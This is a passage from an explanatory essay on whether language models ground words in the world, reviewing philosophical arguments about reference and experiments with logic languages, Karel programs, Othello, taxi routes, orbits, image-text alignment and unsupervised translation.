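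Coelho Mollo and Millière think that neither senses nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. To make the point about the senses, they imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lives. A network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its representations of words would have rich connections to sights, sounds and movements, but the network would still have received only recorded data. They accept that it would have far more information about the world than a text-only model, but regard this as a difference of degree.

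The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing through a causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Smoke meets only the causal condition. It carries information about fire, but if a machine produces smoke without fire, the smoke doesn't misrepresent anything. Natural selection favoured some neurons in the visual system because they respond to edges. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and if one fires when no edge is there, it misrepresents the scene. The selection condition explains how a representation, unlike a mere correlation, can be wrong.

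Text can supply the causal connection, because people see things and write about them, and a model learns from what they wrote. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks and ancient cities. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that models differ from animals in depending on such intermediaries for everything.

### What training selects for

The selection condition is easier to meet with post-training. When developers reward a model for accurate answers, training tends to preserve internal states that help it produce them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states thereby acquire the function of tracking facts. The model can still make mistakes, since a state can have a function without always fulfilling it. Patrick Butlin made a similar distinction in 2021, arguing that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models.

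Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. One difficulty is that human raters often decide which answers count as accurate. A rater who believes that Peano proved incompleteness will reward the model for saying so, which favours states that track what raters believe. Philosophers discuss a similar problem about frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small dark things, so it is hard to say whether natural selection gave them a fly detector or a detector of small dark things. The argument from post-training is stronger when raters check answers against reliable evidence, and stronger still when the reward depends on something other than opinion, such as whether a program runs.

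Coelho Mollo and Millière make the case for text prediction alone "more tentatively". There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their main example is a small model that was trained on records of the board game Othello and developed internal states that track the board. They expect such cases mainly in restricted domains with strict rules.

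This restriction is justified because every move in those Othello records is legal, so tracking the board always helps to predict the next move. But ordinary writers make mistakes. Suppose that 90% of writers complete "Incompleteness was proved by" with "Peano" and 10% with the correct answer, "Gödel". A model that matches those percentages has an average loss of about 0.33. A model that instead gives "Gödel" 90% and "Peano" 10% has a loss of about 2.08, so training would push it towards the error.

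A text-only model could still represent the truth. It might represent both what happened and which writers get it wrong, and use both to predict what they will write. But the training objective rewards representing what happened only as far as this helps predict what people write. So for much of ordinary language, it is unclear whether a state has the function of tracking the world or of tracking what people write about it.

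### Reference without recognition

Externalists about reference hold that someone can refer to beeches without being able to recognise one, and that Luke can refer to Peano while knowing nothing useful about him. A model's word "beech" might likewise refer to beeches even if the model could never pick one out in a photograph. Sceptics can accept this and still say that the model doesn't know what a beech is, because they are talking about what the model can do, while reference here depends on what other people did.

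The requirement of a selection history has the even odder consequence that two models with identical weights can differ in whether their states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. The two would give the same answers, and any probe or intervention would give the same result on both. But only the trained model would meet the requirement, because the other has no history of selection. So no experiment on a model's behaviour or internal states can establish this kind of grounding without evidence about how the model came to be that way.

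*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of why referential grounding matters if it isn't evidence of understanding. The paper is right that a system can have one without the other, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system can have states with content and lack understanding, consciousness or a mind. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of their summary, asked how a model then differs from an industrial controller, which engineers also tune until its internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a model represents a great many quantities, compared with the controller's one or two. The number and organisation of a model's representations would then matter more than the fact that it refers.

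## Tests on logic, programs and described situations

William Merrill and colleagues proved in 2021 that a learner with an assertion oracle can emulate any strongly transparent language, in which an expression denotes the same thing everywhere. A language model only predicts tokens and can't query an oracle, so the proof doesn't show what a real model will learn. It also doesn't cover the harder case, in which the learner must work out how the surrounding text changes what an expression denotes. Researchers have tested both cases with small logics, toy programs, simple stories and board games, where they know what each expression denotes.

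### Learning logic from equations

Wu and colleagues built a strongly transparent language from T (true), F (false), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), ¬ ("not") and brackets. They trained models on 819.2 million sequences such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), each joining two sentences with the same truth value. Neither side was ever a bare T or F, so no sequence directly gave a sentence's truth value.

One model used the design of the smallest GPT-2 and learned by next-token prediction, and the other used the design of RoBERTa and learned by filling in masked tokens. Each had about 87 million parameters. A probe then took a model's vectors for two new sentences and predicted whether the sentences had the same truth value. Its accuracy was 98.8% with the next-token model, compared with about 50% with an untrained copy of the network. Wu and colleagues also ran a test without a probe. They put a new sentence before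 something like "= (T ∧ " and checked whether the model gave T or F the higher probability. The next-token model gave the correct value the higher probability 97% of the time.

As in the proof by Merrill and colleagues, equalities alone don't determine which symbol stands for truth. Swapping the meanings of T and F, and also those of ∧ and ∨, would leave all 819.2 million equations correct.

The 98.8% also depended on an unusual feature of the training data, which included b=a, a=a and b=b for every equation a=b. Leaving out only the reversed equations lowered accuracy to 92.7%, but leaving out the ones with the same sentence on both sides lowered it to chance. In principle the plain equations should be enough, because they never pair a true sentence with a false one, so the model seems to have failed to extract information that the text contains. One possible reason is that the truth value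 of the left side gives at most one bit of information about the right side, which averages about 49 tokens, so a model that ignores truth predicts the text almost as well. Wu and colleagues suggest that equations like a=a make it easier to learn what "=" means, but they point out that people rarely write comparable sentences in English, such as "Corgis are Corgis". They didn't test whether a small proportion of such sentences would be enough.

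Equations are an unusually direct hint about meaning, and Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) looked at less direct ones in *AND does not mean OR*. They gave "and", "or" and "not" five synonyms each, then checked whether training grouped the vectors for the five versions of "and" together, apart from the versions of "or". They made four collections of 100,000 sentences. The first allowed any grammatical sentence, and the second left out sentences that could never be true. In the third, each sentence was the shortest one that was true in two chosen worlds and false in two others. In the fourth, every sentence came with the truth values of its variables.

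The models nearly always distinguished "not", which applies to one sentence, from "and" and "or", which join two. They mostly failed to distinguish "and" from "or". Only a small transformer that was given the truth values distinguished those two perfectly.

Leaving out impossible sentences provides a clue, because "x and not x" never appears while "x or not x" does, but the clue is weak. Even for models trained on the unrestricted collection, at least 97% of the grammatical sentences they produced could be true, so the restriction can't have removed much. The models were also tiny, with at most 545,000 parameters, and Traylor and colleagues examined only the fixed vector that a word has before the model takes context into account. They acknowledge that later layers might encode the difference. Wu and colleagues' next-token model had over 8,000 times as many training sequences, and it could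 hardly have evaluated new sentences so well without distinguishing ∧ from ∨.

### When context changes a denotation

Wu and colleagues then made a small change to their language, keeping the grammar the same, and trained new models in the same way. In the new version, (¬T) also turns every T in the expression beside it into F, and (¬F) turns every F there into T. For example, (¬T) ∨ T is normally true because its right side is true. In the new language, the T on the right counts as false, so the whole sentence is false.

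| Model and test | Original language | Context-dependent language |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| Next-token, probe using all tokens | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Next-token, choosing T or F | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Masked, simple probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Masked, probe using all tokens | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| Masked, choosing T or F | 95.4% | 50.4% |

The masked model's 95.4% shows that it had learned the original language, but its vectors encoded the result in a form that the probes could barely decode. It failed every test on the context-dependent language. The next-token model did much better than chance, averaging 82.5% across five probes. One probe got stuck at about 50%, and the other four averaged about 91%.

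These results don't show that context-dependent meaning is impossible to learn from text. A short program could apply the new rule for ¬, so the language is still emulatable in principle. The new rule is also more complicated than the old one, and Wu and colleagues didn't compare it with an equally complicated rule in a transparent language, so the drop might come from the complexity and not from the context-dependence.

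For English, Wu and colleagues chose *referential opacity*. A context is opaque if replacing an expression in it with another for the same thing can change the truth conditions of the sentence. For example, Lois Lane may believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is. Wu and colleagues prove that this can't happen in a strongly transparent language if the denotation of a sentence depends only on the denotations of its parts. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" would have the same denotation inside the sentence as outside it, and the rest of the sentence is identical, so the two sentences would have the same denotation.

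Wu and colleagues tested the largest GPT-2 and the larger BERT on pairs of sentences. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" differ in truth conditions, because she may not know that they are the same person. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" have the same truth conditions. The pairs used only facts that the models could already complete. Probes for this difference scored 100%, but they could have done so by detecting the verb "wants" alone. So the researchers joined the two kinds of sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed one of the two names. The probe then needed to use information about which verb went with the changed name. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT.

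The models behind this result are old, dating from 2018 and 2019, and the probe saw only one vector for each sentence, which may not have kept track of which verb went with which name. When Wu and colleagues trained each entire model on labelled pairs, accuracy stayed at chance with up to 10,000 examples but eventually came close to 100%. The labels are also debatable. If someone wants to meet a certain man, and he happens to be the first person in space, then in one sense they do want to meet the first person in space.

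Published tests of recent models on opaque contexts are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns a different effect of context. "She will go to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or France" sounds redundant unless the first pair of countries is for a philosophy programme and the second for a mathematics programme. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, found that people and large language models both respond to this difference. So newer models are sensitive to at least some of the ways context affects what a phrase contributes, but this doesn't show that they distinguish what Lois believes from what is true.

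### What a model of programs learns about running them

The effect of almost every command in a program depends on context. "Move forward" takes a robot to a different square depending on its position and direction. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot on an eight-by-eight grid can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up markers.

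The training text contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each program came after five grids and the grids it turned them into, with one token for each square. A model with 350 million parameters started from random weights and learned to predict the next token. By the end of training, when given five new pairs of grids, it wrote a program that fitted all five 92.4% of the time.

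The model could not run programs and got no reward for writing correct ones. But its training text contained the results of running them, so the experiment is closer to Bender and Koller's unit tests than to their Java thought experiment. Bender and Koller had thought a model would need to be equipped to interpret such examples. Jin and Rinard didn't equip their model to do this, and it still learned from the examples.

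The training text never showed the grid partway through a program. Jin and Rinard therefore recorded the model's vectors after each command it wrote and ran the program up to that point. They then trained probes to predict from the vectors the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The best probe scored an average of 82.3% across the three properties. In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose along with the model's success at writing programs.

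Jin and Rinard tested whether the vectors contain only a list of the commands so far and the probe has learned to run them. They changed what the commands meant in two ways. One swapped left and right, and the other reassigned all five commands, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. For each set of new meanings, they ran the same programs again and trained new probes on the same vectors to read the new states. If the vectors held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

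| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Probes always did best with the original meanings, which is evidence that the model represents something about what its programs do. However, the gaps are fairly small and the comparison isn't quite fair. Two commands turn the robot in the original language, but four do in the fully reassigned version, so its direction changes more often and is probably harder to track even from a plain list of commands. Swapping left and right avoids this problem but is a weak test, because the new path is usually a mirror image of the old one. The gap for that swap is 1.7 to 5.9 points, and it would be small whichever side was right.

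Jin and Rinard also argue, less convincingly, that before writing the commands, the model represents what the robot will do. For the state one command ahead, their best probe scored 79.2%, while repeating the true current state scored 83.9%. Two commands ahead, the probe did slightly better, 77.3% to 75.6%.

Recent models predict the output of real code well, but most of that evidence isn't about text-only models. CruxEval, a common test, gives a model a short Python function and an input and asks what the function returns. *CWM* (2025) reports that its Code World Model scored 94.0% when it could reason in words first and 88% when it predicted the whole run line by line. The model did worse when it had to answer directly. *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains that such models train on recordings of programs as they run. If `f(3)` sets `y = x + 1`, the recording gives the value of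 `x` as 3 and then the value of `y` as 4. The Code World Model was therefore not a text-only model, because it was trained on the kind of intermediate state that Jin and Rinard withheld.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) studies a case closer to text prediction alone. Its networks, trained on next-token prediction, learned to track a program's state when print statements revealed the intermediate values. Real code reveals much less, and it may depend on a random number or another computer's reply, neither of which appears in the text.

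CruxEval's functions are also short. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tests whether models can predict the exact output of much larger programs, and their state at two points along the way, without running any code. It tests models as companies serve them to users, which normally means after post-training. The models in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) were probably post-trained too. They were told to act as an interpreter for a language whose rules were written out in the prompt. The paper concludes that models rely more on prior expectations than on such rules.

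### Keys, beakers and Othello boards

Events in a story change what is true. If the only thing in a chest is a key and someone picks the key up, the chest is now empty, even if the writer never mentions it. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for representations of such unstated facts in BART and T5, two models trained on ordinary text. They trained the models further on text from two small domains, without giving them any other information about the situations described. In one domain, people give instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid. The other is a text adventure game with rooms, doors and containers.

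These models revise the vectors for earlier words in the light of later sentences, so linear probes could read a beaker's final contents from the vectors for the words that first described it. The probes got all the facts about a beaker right about 75% of the time, compared with 63% for a baseline that assumed nothing had changed since the start. In the adventure game, they got everything right for 95% to 97% of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 82% for the best baseline. They did much worse on complete situations, getting every beaker right in only 8% of cases for BART and 14% for T5.

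Most of this ability came from the earlier training on ordinary text. Without the extra training on beaker stories, T5's vectors still gave 74%, while a network trained only on those stories reached 63%. When Li, Nye and Andreas edited the vectors directly, the text the models then produced changed in predictable ways.

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own to the player's colour. A move written as "E6" can therefore flip one disc or many, depending on the earlier moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT on lists of such moves. The model started with no information about the rules, or even that the 60 tokens stood for squares on a board.

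After 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It hadn't simply memorised games, because a model trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02% on the normal test games. Probes with a hidden layer could read the contents of each square from the model's vectors with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network.

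Li, Hopkins and colleagues then changed the vectors until the probe read a slightly different board, for example with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. The list of moves stayed the same, but the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the altered board. A model that relied on the list alone should have kept predicting moves that were legal in the real game, so this model was using the information about the board.

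At first only probes with a hidden layer worked well, and linear ones were wrong about a fifth of the time or more. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe works too if it is trained to distinguish "my disc" from "the opponent's disc" instead of black from white, which the first researchers hadn't tried. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

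### Street maps that don't fit together

A model can make legal moves without knowing much about the game. In a hypothetical version of Connect Four, the board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and the players keep dropping discs until it is full. A program that ignores the game and picks any column makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are almost never full. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this example to argue for tests that look further ahead than the next token.

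Their tests use the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages. Two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. If L(s) is the set of continuations that a model allows after a sequence s, then L(s₁) and L(s₂) should be equal when s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state and different when they don't.

Researchers trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some models were trained only on shortest routes, some on shortest routes under varying traffic, and others on random routes.

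| Routes in training | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Same continuations after two routes to the same place | Valid routes when one turn in ten is a random detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

On the usual tests, all three models seemed to have learned the city's layout. But the models trained only on efficient routes mostly allowed different continuations from the same intersection depending on how the taxi had reached it, and their directions failed once detours forced the taxi off course. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the directions from the model trained on random routes. It contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and many that could exist only as flyovers. When they added errors at the same rate to directions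 from the true map, the map drawn from those directions looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors can't explain the model's map.

The test behind the random-route model's 50% figure is stricter than it looks. A model "allows" a turn if it gives the turn a probability above 1%, and a pair of routes fails if there is a single disagreement over which turns are allowed. A pair would therefore fail if a turn had a probability of 0.9% after one route and 1.1% after the other. The same model still found its way 74% of the time when three turns in four were random detours, which would be difficult without a fairly good map.

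In the same study, the Othello model trained on random games did well on these tests and coped with detours. The model trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as its opponents or its own forced moves took it off course. The methods of Li, Hopkins and colleagues had not shown such a large difference between the two models.

Large language models had similar trouble with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it accepted the same further clues after both sets only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models did so 53% of the time.

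### Orbits and the wrong law of gravity

A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a trained model carries over to a new task. If it has learned the state of the world behind its data, it should need only a few examples to learn a task that depends on that state.

A transformer trained on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems predicted orbits almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation it accounted for) above 0.9999. It was then trained further on some examples of the gravitational force on a planet, but its estimates for other cases were poor. When software searched for a formula to describe those estimates, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and in one the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

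Vafa and colleagues gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model on a few labelled games, and repeated this with many different labellings. A model that used the board should give two games the same label whenever they end in the same position. A transformer already trained on Othello and an untrained one both scored 0.70 on this, where 1 is perfect. The trained transformer was worse at giving different boards different labels, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84 for the untrained one.

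The models tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Predicting the next move requires only knowing which moves are legal. This result is compatible with the successful probes, since further training may not make use of everything in a model's vectors.

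Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure with orbits to how the earlier model encoded its data. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins started with unrelated vectors, as related words do in a language model, and training never fully put those vectors in order. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in the model's vectors, so the model lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate forces.

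Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it learned to recover from small errors. When it was given the last 100 positions, its vectors encoded the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two, its vectors encoded the force better (0.999) than the ellipse. Johannes Kepler had described orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a force, so the network given 100 positions had learned something like Kepler's account, and the one given two had learned something like Newton's.

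The networks' task was easier than the earlier one because the sun's pull was the same in every system. An accurate predictor given only two positions has little to compute except the force. But the network given the longer history represented the orbits well, and it made better predictions. Testing only for forces would have understated what it had learned.

### Telling a situation from a set of partial rules

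A collection of rules of thumb can add up to a representation of a situation. Vafa and colleagues' 2025 paper cites work that found "bags of heuristics" inside a GPT model trained on Othello, yet researchers can still read the contents of nearly every square from such a model's vectors. Whether the results of the rules fit together matters more than whether the model uses rules of thumb.

Researchers could use the beaker stories to test whether a model represents the situation they describe. Suppose someone fills the second beaker with red liquid from the first in one story and from the third in another, but all the beakers end up with the same contents in both. A model that represents the situation should treat the two stories alike from then on. A researcher could also edit the model's vectors to represent the second beaker as empty. The model should then stop predicting that anyone will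 drain that beaker. It should also change its predictions about what happens when someone pours the second beaker into a fourth, and its answer to a question about how much red liquid is left. Its descriptions of the other beakers should stay the same. A model that relied only on a rule such as "people don't drain beakers that someone has just drained" could pass one of these tests but not all of them.

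The existing experiments cover parts of this. The Othello edits changed the next move, the Manhattan tests compared different routes to the same place, and the 2025 tests measured how well a model's knowledge carried over to a new task. A model can do well on one and badly on another, so the answer is likely to be a matter of degree. The same is true of people, since someone who drives to work every day can still get lost when one road is closed.

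The kind of text a model learns from seems to matter a great deal. Models trained on random taxi routes and random Othello games were much more coherent than those trained on efficient routes and expert games. Quantity could be part of the reason, since there were 20 million random games for training and only about 110,000 championship games. But taxi models trained on routes in varying traffic did no better than those trained only on the shortest routes, despite having 14 times as much data. Variety therefore seems to matter more than quantity, which is a reason for caution about models trained on ordinary language. People mostly write about what they find likely or worth mentioning and seldom describe situations just to cover every possibility, although fiction, arguments and accident reports describe many unlikely ones.

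## Tests of whether text carries the structure of the perceived world

Beakers, robots and Othello boards are easy to study because a short list of facts describes them completely. No such list exists for colours, animals and street scenes, which people know mostly by perceiving them. A text-only model perceives nothing, but it might still learn from text how these things relate to one another, for example that orange is closer to red than to blue. Someone might then be able to link this structure to the things themselves.

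Researchers have reported three different results, and people often cite one as if it were another. First, a text model's vectors may have a similar structure to those of a system that sees. Second, someone who has pairs matching some words with what they stand for may be able to use them to learn a map between the two sets of vectors that also works for other words. Third, someone may be able to find such a map without any pairs. Bender and Koller's octopus has no pairs, so only a map found without them could help it, and it would first have to see something of the islands.

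### Comparing patterns of distances

Nobody can compare the vectors of two systems number by number, because the seventh number in one has nothing to do with the seventh in the other. But one can compare the distances within each system. Here are some invented figures for four colours:

| Pair | How different the colours look | Distance between the words in a text model |
|---|---|---|
| Red, orange | 2 | 3 |
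| Orange, yellow | 3 | 4 |
| Red, yellow | 5 | 5 |
| Red, blue | 7 | 8 |
| Orange, blue | 8 | 7 |
| Yellow, blue | 9 | 9 |

The pairs rank in nearly the same order in both columns (rank correlation 0.94), so the two spaces have a similar structure. But whoever made the table already knew which colour each word names.

Suppose a learner has both sets of distances but doesn't know which word goes with which colour. There are 24 ways to match four words with four colours. For each one, the learner can take the differences between the two columns, square them and add them up. The correct matching has the lowest total, 4. Swapping "red" and "orange" gives 6, and every other matching gives at least 10. So the learner can find the correct matching without being given any word-colour pairs, although a small error in the distances would make it confuse red with orange.

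This works only because the colours are unevenly spaced. If red, yellow, green and blue were evenly spaced around a circle, eight of the 24 matchings would fit perfectly, since turning the circle or flipping it over changes no distances. The learner also needs both columns, and an octopus that has only listened to the cable has just the column for words.

### Early results on colours, directions and pictures

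Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared text models' vectors for colour words with the positions of the corresponding colours in CIELAB, a colour space whose distances roughly match how different colours look to people. The two structures corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Abdou and colleagues thought a complete match was unlikely because many things besides perception affect how people use colour words.

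In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a few examples could connect a model's words to a space of directions or colours. They showed GPT-2 and GPT-3 a few small grids written out in text, each with a word such as "left", and then asked for the words for other grids. They did the same with colours written as numerical codes. The smaller models did poorly, but the largest could name some directions and colours that the examples had not covered. Julian Michael's octopus learns "lavender" on land in much the same way, after seeing only what "light" and "warm" look like. However, the grids and colour codes were also text, and the web has many lists of colour names with their codes.

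Jack Merullo and colleagues, also in 2022, trained linear maps from different image models to a text model, using captioned photographs and leaving the models themselves unchanged. The text model could then describe new pictures. An image model trained without any language was as good as the others at conveying properties such as an animal's size, but worse at conveying whether it was a hippo or an elephant. Since a linear map can do little more than rotate, stretch and shear a space, much of the structure must already have been in the models. But the researchers needed many captions to find the maps.

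### Whether pictures and captions have the same neighbours

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks converge on the same representation of reality as they improve, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things.

The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, an image model identified the ten most similar pictures, and a language model identified the ten captions most similar to the picture's own. The score is the share of those ten pictures whose captions were also among the ten captions, averaged over all the pictures. Language models that predicted text better tended to score higher.

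Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. With 1,024 pictures, a typical pairing of an image model with a language model scored 0.135, while chance would give about 0.01. With 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when the collection grew in the same way.

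The reason seems to be that in a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour is often just another car. In a huge one, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that mentions the same make. When Koepke and colleagues lengthened the lists as the collection grew, to always cover the nearest 1%, the agreement held steady. The models therefore agree about broad categories, but much less about which of many similar things are most alike.

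Agreement between images and text might be low because short captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues therefore tried captions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances, images and text then reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two image models. Within a single class of object, however, they reached 77–85%, so they seem to share more than coarse structure.

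Koepke and colleagues also found, even after excluding models with post-training, that recent language models no longer match images better as they improve on tests of reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this to noisy captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the overlap between neighbours was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful, human-written descriptions. It was still 0.59 with those descriptions cut to a tenth of their length. The overlap itself rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But the study used only 1,024 pictures at a time, so its results concern the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues don't dispute.

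Some of the agreement requires very little learning. Schnaus and colleagues (discussed below) found that even raw pixels match captions better than chance. They suggest this is because similar things tend to have similar backgrounds, such as green fields behind farm animals. Larger networks can also score higher merely because of their size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that sharing neighbours is a much weaker condition than having the same representation.

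Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that better models will not close the gap between image and text representations, because pictures and text contain different information. For example, two photographs of small birds on branches had almost identical captions (a similarity of 0.97), but the similarity between the photographs in an image model was only −0.06. On average, the similarity scores of an image model and a text model differed about three times as much as those of two text models.

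That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because two image models in the same table, trained in different ways, differ by a factor of 10.9. The measure therefore depends heavily on how a model spreads out its similarities, and not just on whether it learned from pictures. Gideoni and colleagues also tested 15,455 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models put the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, and image models less than 45%. This is good evidence that the two structures differ, but the image models do worse here because pictures lack the relevant information, since the relation between a country and its capital is hard to photograph.

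### When someone supplies the pairs

A map between two models' representations that works for new words is better evidence of shared structure than a similarity score. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) looked for such a map between 23 language models and 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. For each word, they calculated the direction of change in a language model's internal state that would most increase the word's probability. They did the same for each object class in the classifiers. They then fitted a rotation to align the two sets of directions, using about 585 class names, and tested it on 120 other classes.

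When Murphy and Brostow rotated a language model's direction for a new class into a classifier, the odds the classifier assigned to that class rose about twentyfold relative to the other classes. A rotation fitted to shuffled names had almost no effect. The transfer also worked from classifiers to language models, and for all 437 pairs of models. Because Murphy and Brostow intervened on the models, the result shows that the shared structure affects what the models do.

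On a logarithmic scale, the effect was only 20–23% as strong as that of the receiving model's own direction, and about two-thirds of it also raised closely related classes. The classifiers also weren't entirely free of language. People had chosen their 1,000 classes from WordNet, a database of English words, and sorted the training photographs into them, so the classifiers had learned to divide up the world much as English nouns do. Murphy and Brostow found no such match for image models trained without labels, although the ordinary vectors of those models do resemble those of language models.

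About 585 pairs is far fewer than Merullo and colleagues used, but it is still a lot to grant the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small number of captioned pictures, uses them to find a rough linear map, and then refines the map with large numbers of unmatched pictures and sentences. It did better than earlier methods, including others that used unmatched data. This partly answers Jesse Dunietz's question about how far a very small toehold could take a learner, because it shows that unmatched data become more useful once the learner has some matched pairs.

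Sometimes the training data pair speech with descriptions of the scene. For *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Wu, Ma and colleagues trained small models from scratch on transcripts of young children talking with adults. The transcripts include notes on what is happening, such as that the child takes a book. The researchers gave each word two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the tokens themselves did not link "book" in the notes to "book" in speech.

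One test gave the trained models a note about a child asking for a new book, followed by the child saying "I love this". The models assigned a higher probability to the spoken word "book" after this note than after the same note about a toy. Early in training, how often the word's note token and speech token had appeared near each other explained a good part of this effect, but it explained less as training continued and the effect grew.

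Wu, Ma and colleagues traced the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. Switching off about seven of these heads raised the model's loss on the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of other heads left it almost unchanged at 4.76. They found similar but weaker effects in models that received photographs instead of notes.

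They describe this as the emergence of symbol grounding. It shows that a model trained on next-token prediction can learn to connect words with scenes when the data contain both. But an observer had recorded the scene and the speech side by side, much as a parent holds up a book and says "book", whereas the octopus hears only the speech. In the experiments without photographs, the scene also consisted of words that a human observer had chosen, so the models learned to connect one set of symbols with another.

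### Translation without translated examples

Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that their conclusion would seem to be in trouble if translation systems trained on unmatched text in two languages became as accurate as ordinary ones. These systems rely on the same idea as the colour example. If "dog" is close to "cat" and far from "Tuesday" in English text, the corresponding French words should be arranged similarly.

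In 2017, Alexis Conneau and colleagues presented a system that translated single words without having learned from a dictionary. Its first guess at the Spanish for an English word was right about 82% of the time, as often as a comparable system that had learned from one. For Chinese, it was right about 33% of the time, and the system with a dictionary 43%. A year later, Anders Søgaard and colleagues found that the method did much worse with some languages that have complicated word endings, such as Finnish.

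Whole sentences are harder to translate without learning from translated examples. In 2019, a system built by Mikel Artetxe and colleagues without such examples scored 22.5 from English into German on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. It slightly outscored the winner of a 2014 competition, which had learned from translated examples, but by 2019 the best system of that kind scored 35. In 2020, Yunsu Kim and colleagues compared methods on ten translation tasks and found that systems trained on only 50,000 translated sentences beat the best system trained on none in every task.

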